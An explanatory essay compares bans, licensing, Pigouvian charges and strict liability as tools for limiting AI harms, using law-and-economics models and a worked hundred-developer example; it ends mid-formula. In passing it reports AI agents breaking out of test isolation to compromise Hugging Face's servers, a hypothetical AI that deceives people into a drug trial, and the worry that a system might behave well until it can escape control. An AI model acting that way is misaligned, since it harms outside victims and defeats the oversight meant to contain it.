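# When bans work better than licensing or liability for AI harms

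## What are bans, licences, charges and liability?

Bans, licences, charges and liability are the four main legal instruments governments can use to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A ban forbids an activity. A licensing rule allows the activity only after an authority has approved the particular applicant, system or use. A charge, which may be a tax, a fee or a permit that firms can trade, makes the activity more expensive but lets people choose whether to do it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Governments already apply all four to AI. A ban is the crudest because it stops good uses along with bad ones, but under some conditions it leaves society better off than the other three would.

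The usual economic reason for these instruments is an externality, which is a harm that an activity imposes on people who had no part in the decision to do it. Traffic is the standard example. Researchers at the San Francisco County Transportation Authority estimated that ride-hail vehicles such as Uber's and Lyft's caused over half of the rise in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016. A passenger who orders a car weighs the fare against the convenience, but has no reason to consider how much the car delays everyone else. The developer of an AI tool that strangers can use for fraud is in a similar position. It collects the revenue while other people bear the losses, so it may release the tool even when the losses exceed the revenue.

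### When each instrument acts, and what the state must know

In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, the economist Steven Shavell (2003) sorts legal interventions by timing into steps that prevent an act, penalties for the act whether or not harm follows, and penalties that apply only once harm has occurred. Lawyers call interventions before the harm *ex ante* and those after it *ex post*, so bans, licences and charges are ex ante and liability is ex post. A ban can work in either of the first two ways. For example, a fence around a reservoir keeps polluters out, while a fine for trespassing punishes people who enter but doesn't physically stop them. Bans on AI practices mostly resemble the fine, because nothing physically stops a company from doing what the law forbids.

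One such ban is in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces with this year's amendments in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or from CCTV footage. Legislators needed to make one judgement about the whole class of databases, and a regulator enforcing the ban needs to show that somebody built one in the forbidden way. Nobody has to find out how careful the company was or how much good its database might do. The ban therefore requires less information, but it also applies to companies with excellent safeguards and a useful purpose.

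A licence requires the state to know far more. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, a manufacturer seeking a driverless vehicle permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must now test with a safety driver on board, then test without one, and only then apply to carry paying customers. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured demonstration that its hardware, software and operations are safe, and DMV staff must be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. The DMV's work continues after approval. On November 11, 2026, it changed the robotaxi company Waymo's permit to keep its cars off freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

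To set a charge, the state needs to estimate the harm that each unit of the activity causes, but it needs to know little else, and it can do without knowing what the activity is worth to the people who engage in it. San Francisco taxes fares for rides that begin in the city, at 3.25% for a single ride and 1.5% for a shared one, and the San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)* lists rides in autonomous vehicles among those taxed. The tax is a charge on congestion rather than on AI, so it also applies to Uber and Lyft rides with human drivers. It matches the harm only roughly because it depends on the fare and not the traffic, so a trip at three in the morning is taxed at the same rate as one at rush hour. Shavell observed that governments rarely use taxes set equal to expected harm, though he thought they should use them more.

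Liability requires the least knowledge in advance. Clearview AI, an American company, built its facial recognition database by scraping billions of images from platforms such as Facebook, which is roughly what the EU clause forbids. In the United States, plaintiffs alleged that the scraping broke an Illinois law on biometric data and the privacy laws of several other states, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The complaint came from people whose faces Clearview had collected, and no official had to inspect the company's plans before it began.

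How much a court must know depends on the liability rule. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, defines the two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were, so the court needs to establish only who caused the accident and what the harm was. Under negligence, the more common rule, the injurer pays only if they took less care than the court considers due, so the court must also work out how much care was due and what the injurer did. This is easy enough when a driver ran a red light, but it may be very hard when a company trained a model on one mixture of data rather than another.

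Shavell concludes from comparisons like these that, in general, the less the state knows about the danger of an act compared with what the people who might commit it know, the later it should step in. His example is a live wire left exposed. If the state has no idea how likely anyone is to step on it, a penalty based on actual injuries will work better than a penalty for leaving wires exposed. Conversely, if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of a later penalty will not deter them, and the state does better to prevent the use or, where it can reach the users, to tell them of the danger.

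AI does not fall clearly on either side of that line. A developer knows better than any ministry how much testing it skipped, which favours having the law wait until harm occurs. But both may be unable to predict how others will use a tool with thousands of uses, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that preventive rules on AI therefore risk being too broad. They think the case for prevention is strongest when harm is fast or irreversible, as with an attack on critical infrastructure or a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic image, video or recording) in the last days of an election campaign. They also note that developers bear the initial cost of preventive rules and usually pass it on to customers. When the law waits, victims bear the initial cost and must seek compensation through a process that may be slow and uncertain.

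### Rules and standards

Any of the four instruments can be written as a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what the law forbids or requires, while a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, gets its specific content only when somebody judges a case. California's permits for driverless vehicles involve both. The minimum mileage is a number that anyone can check, but the department can also revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, a phrase that the regulations don't define, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as enacted, centred on a standard, which required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. Each form has drawbacks, which depend largely on how often the same question comes up.

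A bright-line ban forbids an activity outright, and an authority can establish a breach without weighing costs and benefits case by case. The EU's clause on face scraping comes close. Other clauses of the same article are also labelled prohibitions but leave a good deal to judgement. The first forbids manipulative AI techniques that distort a person's behaviour, but only where they cause or are "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm, and a regulator has to decide what is likely and what is significant. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment.

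### Mixtures and borderline cases

In practice, legal systems combine these instruments. A driverless taxi in San Francisco needs a state permit, its operator pays the city's tax on the fare, and a pedestrian it injures can sue. Shavell explains such overlaps with the example of fire. An inspector can easily check whether a restaurant has sprinklers and can be fairly sure they are worth having, so the law requires them. But no inspector can monitor the oily rags in the storage closet. The threat of liability gives owners a reason to handle the rags safely, at least if they have something to lose, while the sprinkler requirement applies even to owners with too little money to fear a lawsuit. This is also why obeying safety regulations does not generally protect a company from a suit.

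The boundaries between the instruments are also blurry. San Francisco's tax comes to 65 cents on a $20 fare, and people still take taxis. A tax of $200 a ride would remove nearly all taxis from the streets, even with no law against them. A charge that exceeds what anyone could gain from an activity is effectively a ban, and a lower charge becomes more like a ban as it rises.

Exceptions can likewise turn a ban into something close to a licence. Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, also prohibits police from using live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. For each use, the police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which must find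 the use necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop at once and delete the results. Where a country allows these uses, its police are in much the same position as an applicant for a permit. But the Act lets each member state decide whether to allow them at all, and in states that have not, they remain banned.

California has deliberately moved a ban in that direction. Until April 2026 it barred driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,001 pounds from its roads. New regulations then opened them to driverless freight, as Insurance Journal reported in *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026), and makers of heavy trucks can now apply for permits. The Waymo order did the reverse, adding a ban on one kind of road to an existing licence.

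### An example with a hundred developers

The instruments can be compared on the same figures using an invented case. Suppose that 100 developers, 90 careful and 10 reckless, each want to release an AI tool. Any release could lead to a disaster that costs outsiders $30 billion, but the chance is 1 in 15,000 for a careful developer and 1 in 100 for a reckless one. The expected harm of a release is the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss. Reckless developers also gain more from a release, perhaps because they save on testing and get to market sooner. Each developer knows which kind it is, but the regulator cannot tell them apart.

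| | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 90 | 10 |
| Gain to each from releasing | $10 million | $20 million |
| Chance that a release causes the $30 billion loss | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected harm from each release | $2 million | $300 million |
| Gain minus expected harm, each | +$8 million | −$280 million |
| Total for the group | +$720 million | −$2,800 million |

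This example judges outcomes by Shavell's measure, which is the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm they do and the cost of enforcing the law. A higher total is better, and the gains of reckless people count like anyone else's. The measure leaves out who wins and who loses, and any special dread of disaster, because Shavell argues that taxes and insurance can deal with both. Leaving out dread is harder to accept when the loss is $30 billion. A public that would pay more than $300 million to remove a 1 in 100 chance of such a loss has a stronger reason to want a ban than the table suggests. Some people defend bans on other grounds. García Majado (2025) explains in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that the EU's prohibitions rest on the view that nobody can use these practices without putting fundamental rights at risk.

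With no rule, every developer releases its tool because each gains by doing so. Total welfare is then 90 × 8 − 10 × 280, or −$2,080 million. If only the careful developers released their tools, the total would be +$720 million, the best any instrument could achieve here. If everyone obeyed a ban and it cost nothing to enforce, the total would be zero. The ban would avoid the $2,800 million net loss from reckless developers but give up the $720 million net benefit from careful ones.

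These figures are averages over possible outcomes, and they differ from what a regulator would see. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred releases ends in disaster is about 1 in 10. So about nine times out of ten, a country with no rule would gain $1,100 million and lose nothing, and anyone who had called for a ban would appear to have been wrong.

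## When is liability enough, and when does it fail?

If every developer in the example could pay the full $30 billion, no instrument could do better than strict liability. A careful developer would expect to pay $2 million in damages for a gain of $10 million, so it would release its tool. A reckless one would expect to pay $300 million for a gain of $20 million, so it wouldn't. Total welfare would be +$720 million, compared with zero under a ban. The regulator wouldn't need to work out which developers were reckless, because each developer already knows whether it is.

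In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) identified four factors that decide between liability and safety regulation. They are whether the people who create a risk know more about it than the state does, whether they could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Liability looks better when injurers know more. It also tends to be cheaper, because courts have work to do only after an accident, while a government pays its inspectors whether or not anything goes wrong. Regulation looks better when injurers have too little money or victims are unlikely to sue, because a rule that applies beforehand doesn't depend on injurers being able to pay or victims suing.

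Shavell thought that the law roughly followed this pattern in choosing between liability and regulation. If someone cuts down a tree and it lands on a neighbour's garage, no authority could have known much about that tree in advance, and the person responsible is easy to identify and can afford the damage, so the case is left to tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Governments regulate other risks directly, because a nuclear accident or dam collapse can cost more than the owner has, and an illness that appears decades after exposure to a chemical may be impossible to trace.

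AI can cause harms of all these kinds. The table applies the four factors to three of them.

| | An AI agent breaks into one company's servers | A hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of applicants | A release causes a $30 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer, though a regulator can compare results across applicants | The developer knows how it tested, but nobody has a record of such losses |
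| Can the injurer pay? | Usually | Usually | Only if it is very large or well insured |
| Will victims sue? | Yes, if they can trace the agent | Seldom, because each loss is small and hard to prove | Yes, if the courts still work and can trace the cause |
| What does liability cost to run? | Little, with one dispute to settle | A lot for each dollar recovered | Nothing until the disaster, then a great deal |
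| Is liability enough? | Often | Rarely | Not by itself |

A break-in of this kind happened in the summer of 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, but according to Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If OpenAI had kept poorer records, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to sue.

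### The case for strict liability

Most American injury claims rest on negligence, which law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* is too narrow for advanced AI. He compares it with a road accident. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, courts largely don't examine a developer's decision to release a model at all. If a developer runs all the standard safety tests and a criminal then gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards probably wouldn't hold.

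Weil would therefore have courts treat developing frontier models, the most capable ones, as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. American law already applies strict liability to such activities, which include blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Developers would pay for the foreseeable harm that makes the activity dangerous, even if they had followed every best practice. He thinks this matters because best practices for AI may not be good enough, and no regulator can write rules that ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability.

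This is also the best argument for liability over a ban. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will weigh that harm against the benefits of a release and go ahead when the benefits are larger, whereas a ban stops the release either way. Weil adds that if the benefits of fast AI development outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at much the same pace with the damages included in the price.

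Porcaro reaches a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face breach. He suggests that the law might let a victim recover full damages from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. But he notes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and data theft is neither. State legislatures could remove this obstacle by statute. Kahn (2026) reported in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that the idea has gained support since the breach, but warned that it might not work, could hold back open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

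Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove who caused the harm. This objection from causation is strongest for the rejected job applicants in the table. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* points out that victims of AI have no access to the logs, the model's documentation or the choices behind its training data. Claims over discrimination or damaged reputations are also usually small and hard to prove. The usual reply is that the law can ease the burden of proof, for example by making companies hand over their records or by presuming the causal link when the evidence is too technical for a claimant to assemble.

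That reply works when someone can sue. Weil concedes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI-driven election interference or misinformation, and that some contributions to risk are too indirect for any court to impose liability. For example, if one company publishes details of its model and a rival then carelessly rushes out a product to stay ahead, the rival's victims can't plausibly sue the first company. Easier proof doesn't help with harms like these, so a government that wants to limit them needs another instrument.

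Where claims are possible, though, liability can still deter developers even when many disasters never lead to a paid claim. In the example, a reckless developer able to pay in full would hold back as long as more than 1 in 15 disasters led to a paid claim, because a fifteenth of $300 million is $20 million, which is all the developer stands to gain.

### Developers that cannot pay

Now suppose that each developer has assets of $1 billion. A company can't lose more than it has, so a reckless developer facing a 1 in 100 chance of disaster expects to pay only $10 million. It gains $20 million by releasing the tool, so it goes ahead. The careful developers release theirs too, and total welfare falls to −$2,080 million, the same as with no rule. A ban that everyone obeyed would now be $2,080 million better than strict liability, although it was $720 million worse when developers could pay for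 all the harm they caused.

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages a court could award. The threat of a lawsuit still has some effect on such a company, but the effect stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets. A developer with $1 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $300 billion disaster as a $1 billion one. Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would come to $10 trillion, and no AI developer could pay more than a small part of that. A developer would pay nothing after a disaster that left no working courts or no one to collect damages.

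A company can be judgment-proof even when the harm is smaller than a catastrophe. Character.ai, which lets users chat with AI characters, reached a valuation of $1 billion in little over a year. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. Character.ai agreed to settle five of the cases early in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. It then had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

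In December the company announced a bid of over $32 million for its app, brand and models, and another of $20 million from Disney for a licence to its technology and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Families with unsettled claims must now compete for the proceeds with everyone else the company owes. The lawsuits weren't the only cause of its collapse, as the company also blamed high development costs. They did have some effect on its conduct. After the families sued, it blocked users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots, but by then the deaths had already happened. With so little left, the company also has less reason to fear another lawsuit.

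Lawmakers can deal with this by requiring developers to carry insurance or set money aside before release. In the example, a reckless developer decides not to release once its expected payment exceeds $20 million. At a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, that requires more than $2 billion of cover. If only half of all harms lead to a paid claim, the figure doubles to more than $4 billion. The requirement would barely affect careful developers, whose expected payment on $2 billion of cover is about $133,000, and welfare would return to +$720 million.

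The required cover is far below the $30 billion loss because deterrence only has to outweigh the developer's gain. But $2 billion of cover would leave the victims of a disaster $28 billion short, so a government that wants them compensated, as well as the harm prevented, would have to require much more.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would address insolvency differently, by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse, he would have courts add punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation to reflect the risk the developer took.

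His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial. It struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a system that deceives people to meet a recruitment target might do much worse with a more ambitious goal. The participants can sue for their injuries, and their case lets a court also charge the company for that larger danger while it can still pay. The Hugging Face breach might also be such a case, since the agents took little of value but showed they could break into other companies' systems.

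The scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but that with only 10 they probably can't make developers guard against the most extreme risks. In the invented example, a developer with $1 billion would face the full expected cost of a $30 billion disaster only if there were about 30 near-miss judgments of $1 billion for each disaster. Fewer would be enough to deter a reckless developer. With two near misses per disaster, it would have a 3 in 100 chance of losing its $1 billion, an expected loss of $30 million, which is more than it stands to gain.

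These sums depend on somebody noticing the near misses and on courts putting a price on disasters that never happened. Weil acknowledges that methods for estimating those risks still need research. He also worries that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so there might be no warning. If near misses prove rare, he would consider requiring approval for AI models, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

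### What insurers could do

Requiring insurance can create moral hazard, meaning that people who know an insurer will pay for their accidents have less reason to avoid them. But insurers also want to avoid paying, so they may inspect customers, charge the dangerous ones more, make customers bear part of each loss or refuse to cover them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject, though he writes that it did not fund the research.

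Trout finds that insurers have the most room to reduce harm when an accident would be catastrophic and its victims would not be the company's customers. Such victims can't punish an unsafe company by taking their business elsewhere, and people tend to misjudge rare disasters. He sees both problems at the leading AI companies, along with overconfident founders and a race for market share. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

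For that reason, he thinks a broad mandate to buy ordinary insurance would be wrong. He would limit the mandate to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude. Ideally, the developers would buy this cover from a single specialised insurer that they owned jointly, which would give each a reason to worry about the others' safety. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form unless the law required it. The mandate would also bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary (a "pure captive").

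A common objection is that nobody can price a loss that has never happened. This matters because the $2 billion figure assumed that each developer pays for its own risk. Suppose instead that the insurer can't tell careful developers from reckless ones and charges them all the same premium. The average chance of disaster across the hundred developers is about 1 in 940, so $2.1 billion of cover would cost each one around $2.2 million. Even the reckless developers would pay that, so the mandate would deter nobody.

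But the insurer doesn't need an exact price. A reckless developer in the example is 150 times as dangerous as a careful one, and the insurer only needs to detect part of that difference. With $4 billion of cover and every claim paid, it could underestimate a reckless developer's risk by almost half, or overestimate a careful one's by a factor of 37, and its premiums would still keep out only the reckless one. Insurers have had to price catastrophic risks before, and Trout reviews their record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Whether they could do it for AI depends mainly on how much a thorough inspection reveals. If inspectors can't tell a reckless developer from a careful one, mandatory insurance won't help much.

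### Using liability and regulation together

So far liability has mostly had to work alone, but Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that it is usually better to combine it with regulation. In his model each party spends an amount *x* on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, and an accident does harm *h*, which is larger for some parties than for others. The best level of care is the one that minimises the total cost to society:

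*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

Under liability a party minimises its own costs instead. If its assets are *y* and the probability that a victim sues is *q*, those costs are:

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × (*h* or *y*, whichever is smaller)

If victims always sue and the party can always pay, its expected liability equals the expected harm, and liability alone is ideal. Otherwise parties take too little care, although those that could do more harm still take more care than the rest, at least until the harm reaches the limit of their assets. A regulator can make everyone take care, whether or not they have money, but it doesn't know how much harm each party could do, so it sets a single standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous.

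Shavell illustrates this with accidents that do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally likely. The best single standard, used alone, requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard when parties have $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, and also when parties have $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time. The standard does better when parties have $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time.

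In the first two of these cases, combining regulation with liability is better still. With $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the regulator can lower the standard to $70, which affects only parties whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm. Everyone else spends more than $70 anyway for fear of a lawsuit, and the lower standard spares the safest parties unnecessary spending. With $70,000 and a 65% chance, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it returns to $86.12, and liability no longer adds anything.

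The model leaves out bans, because every party in it continues its activity and chooses only how much care to take. But a ban is also a uniform rule, so the same comparison suggests that it is most wasteful where parties differ widely and can pay for the harm they do, as in the example with full payment. It should be less wasteful where parties are similar, and more useful where they can't pay. A government can also combine a uniform rule with liability without banning anything, for instance by requiring insurance or a safety test for entry and keeping those who enter liable for harm.

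Shavell also extends the model to cases like the cancer-causing insecticide, where the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties don't. Being able to pay in full doesn't solve that problem. If the reckless developer in the example believed its chance of disaster was 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100, it would expect to pay $15 million for a gain of $20 million. It would then release its tool even if it had $30 billion to pay damages. The overconfident founders Trout describes may well make this mistake.

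### AI liability law in December 2026

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026, to bring a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers software, including AI. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses a customer's money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

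The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, and that a Green member wanted it to cover testing and development, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on this year's amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

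In the United States, liability for AI still rests mostly on ordinary tort law, which differs from state to state. The Character.ai settlements ended five of the best-known cases without a verdict. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

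Members of Congress have proposed both limiting and expanding liability for AI harms. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models. The same year, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. More recently, a bipartisan group of senators has pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

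## When is a ban better than a charge?

A charge avoids two weaknesses of liability. The developer pays before anything goes wrong, so no victim has to sue, and it pays for the risk of a disaster instead of the disaster itself. A developer with $1 billion could not cover a $30 billion loss, but it could pay $300 million for a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. If the regulator in the example could charge each careful developer $2 million and each reckless one $300 million, only the careful ones would release their tools, and total welfare would be +$720 million.

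The regulator can't charge reckless developers more, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It has to charge every developer the same amount. A ban may then be better, depending on which developers drop out first as the charge rises. Economists reached that answer through the older question of whether the state should set the price of a harmful activity or its quantity.

### Setting a price or a quantity

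*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman 1974) is the standard treatment. A regulator that wants cleaner air can put a price on pollution and let a firm decide how much to clean up, or it can order the firm to clean up a fixed amount. If the regulator knew everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because it could set the price that leads to the right amount. But it doesn't know exactly what cleaning up will cost. Under a price, the firm does less if the work turns out to be expensive and more if it turns out to be cheap, whereas an order makes it do the same amount whatever the cost.

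Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price over the order, Δ, is approximately:

Δ = (σ² × *B″*) / (2 × *C″*²) + σ² / (2 × *C″*)

Marginal cost is the cost of cleaning up one more unit. The variance σ² measures how unsure the regulator is about marginal cost, and *C″* is how fast marginal cost rises as the firm cleans up more. *B″* is how fast the benefit of cleaning up one more unit changes, and it is negative when the first improvements in dirty air do the most good. The price is better when Δ is positive.

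Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see why:

Δ = ½ × (σ² / *C″*²) × (*C″* + *B″*)

The middle term, σ² / *C″*², is the variance of the amount the firm cleans up under a price. This variation saves money because the firm cleans up more when doing so is cheap, but it also sometimes leaves the air much dirtier than it should be. If marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, the savings are larger and the state should set a price. Otherwise, it should fix the quantity.

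The same data centre could call for a charge on its carbon emissions and a limit on its power use. Weitzman (2018) notes in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that the damage comes from the total stock of carbon in the atmosphere, and that a few years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to it. Each extra ton therefore does about the same harm, and a carbon tax works well. But if one more megawatt would black out the town next door, the harm rises very steeply at that point, and a limit on power use is safer than a price.

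Uncertainty about the harm itself doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes both instruments worse by the same amount. Weitzman gives an exception in a footnote, and it may matter more for AI than the formula does. If cleaning up tends to be expensive when it does the most good, a price leads the firm to cut back on it at the worst time, which favours the order.

### A quantity of zero

A ban sets the quantity of an activity at zero. Weitzman's formula is a poor guide to bans because he derived it for small departures from a best amount that lies between zero and the maximum. The choice to release an AI tool is often all or nothing, which doesn't fit the formula either.

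If an industry may respond to a tax by cleaning up completely or not at all, that can strengthen the case for the tax rather than for an all-or-nothing rule. Goodkind and Coggins (2015) found in *The Weitzman price corner* that when costs are very uncertain, this possibility gives the tax an extra advantage and can reverse a recommendation to control the quantity. One explanation is that in Weitzman's formula the swings in cleanup under a price grow without limit as costs become more uncertain, but a real firm can't clean up less than nothing or more than everything. This limits the mistakes a tax can cause. If costs turn out to be extreme, the best outcome may also be all or nothing, which a tax allows and a fixed order for partial cleanup does not.

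*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell 2002) objects more broadly that Weitzman's case for quantity limits depends on restricting the tax to a single rate. Governments already tax income at rates that rise with income, and they could tax pollution at a rate that rises with the harm. The firm would then pay a tax equal to the harm it caused, and no fixed limit could improve on that. This holds even if the state is unsure how bad the harm is, provided the tax equals the expected harm. The state also needs less information to set this tax than to set the best limit, which requires knowing the range of the firm's possible costs as well as the harm.

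In their view, a quantity limit is a badly designed tax, with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate above it. A ban sets the limit at zero, so the prohibitive rate applies from the first unit.

This is a strong argument against bans, but it requires the state to observe how much harmful output each firm produces. A regulator can measure the sulphur dioxide coming out of a chimney, but when a developer releases a tool, the regulator can't see how dangerous the release is. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that harm and costs are unrelated, which is reasonable for pollution, since the effect of a gas on people's lungs has little to do with the price of filters. They say that a somewhat different tax would still do better if the two were related, so observation is the more important assumption. In the example, harm and costs are closely related, because skipping tests makes a release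 more dangerous and more profitable.

### When the state can't measure the harm

*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the law professor Robert Cooter, distinguishes a price, which is money people must pay to do something the law permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something the law forbids. Cooter suggested that officials set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best overall, and impose a sanction if they know what conduct is right but can't measure the harm in each case. The magazine *Regulation* summarised his rule in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985).

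San Francisco's tax on rides fits the first half of the rule, because the city can estimate how much a ride adds to traffic but nobody knows the ideal number of rides. Sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented fit the second half, because a legislature can conclude that the right number is zero without estimating how much each image harms its victim. Cooter also thought economists tend to overlook that some wrongs shouldn't be for sale at any price, and many people would say that about these images.

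A sanction is also easier to get roughly right. Most penalties are far larger than what offenders stand to gain, so moderate changes in their size make little difference to what people do, whereas even small changes in a charge affect behavior. If the regulator in the example caught every violator, a fine of either $25 million or $250 million for releasing a tool would stop all one hundred developers. With a charge, 90 of them would go ahead at $9 million but not at $11 million.

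Cooter's rule works less well when only some instances of an activity are wrong. In the example, 90 of the 100 releases do more good than harm, so officials can't say that releasing a tool is wrong in itself. If a ban is still the best policy, there must be another reason for it.

### When those who gain most do the most harm

The effect of a charge depends on selection, the relation between how much people gain from an activity and how much harm they cause. A uniform charge drives out the people who gain least, so it works well if they are also the most dangerous and makes matters worse if they are the safest. The table shows the effects of different charges in the example, and in a variant where reckless developers gain $5 million from a release instead of $20 million. The charge itself doesn't count as a loss, because it only moves money from developers to the state.

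| Charge per release | Who releases if the reckless gain $20 million | Total welfare | Who releases if the reckless gain $5 million | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5 million | Everyone | −$2,080 million | Everyone | −$2,230 million |
| $5–10 million | Everyone | −$2,080 million | Only the careful | +$720 million |
| $10–20 million | Only the reckless | −$2,800 million | Nobody | 0 |
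| Over $20 million | Nobody | 0 | Nobody | 0 |

In the original example, a charge between $10 million and $20 million is worse than no rule, because it drives out the 90 developers worth having and leaves the ten reckless ones. The best uniform charge is so high that nobody would pay it, which makes it a ban. If the reckless developers gained only $5 million, a charge of, say, $7 million would drive out only them, which is as good a result as an all-knowing regulator could achieve.

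Tradable permits have the same problem. If the regulator auctioned ten permits, the reckless developers would outbid the careful ones for all of them, and welfare would again be −$2,800 million. Giving out ten permits by lottery and forbidding resale would be much better, but it would still lose $208 million on average, since one permit in ten would go to a reckless developer.

The economist Zi Yang Kang worked out exactly when a ban is the best policy in cases like this. In the model of Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, the regulator can't observe how much harm each user does, so it can only set a price for the good that they use. That price may vary with the amount bought in any way the regulator likes, which deals with the objection that Weitzman allowed only a single rate. A ban is the best of all these price schedules if and only if, for every cutoff *t*:

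*c* + E[ξ | θ > *t*] ≥ *v′*(0) × E[θ | θ > *t*]

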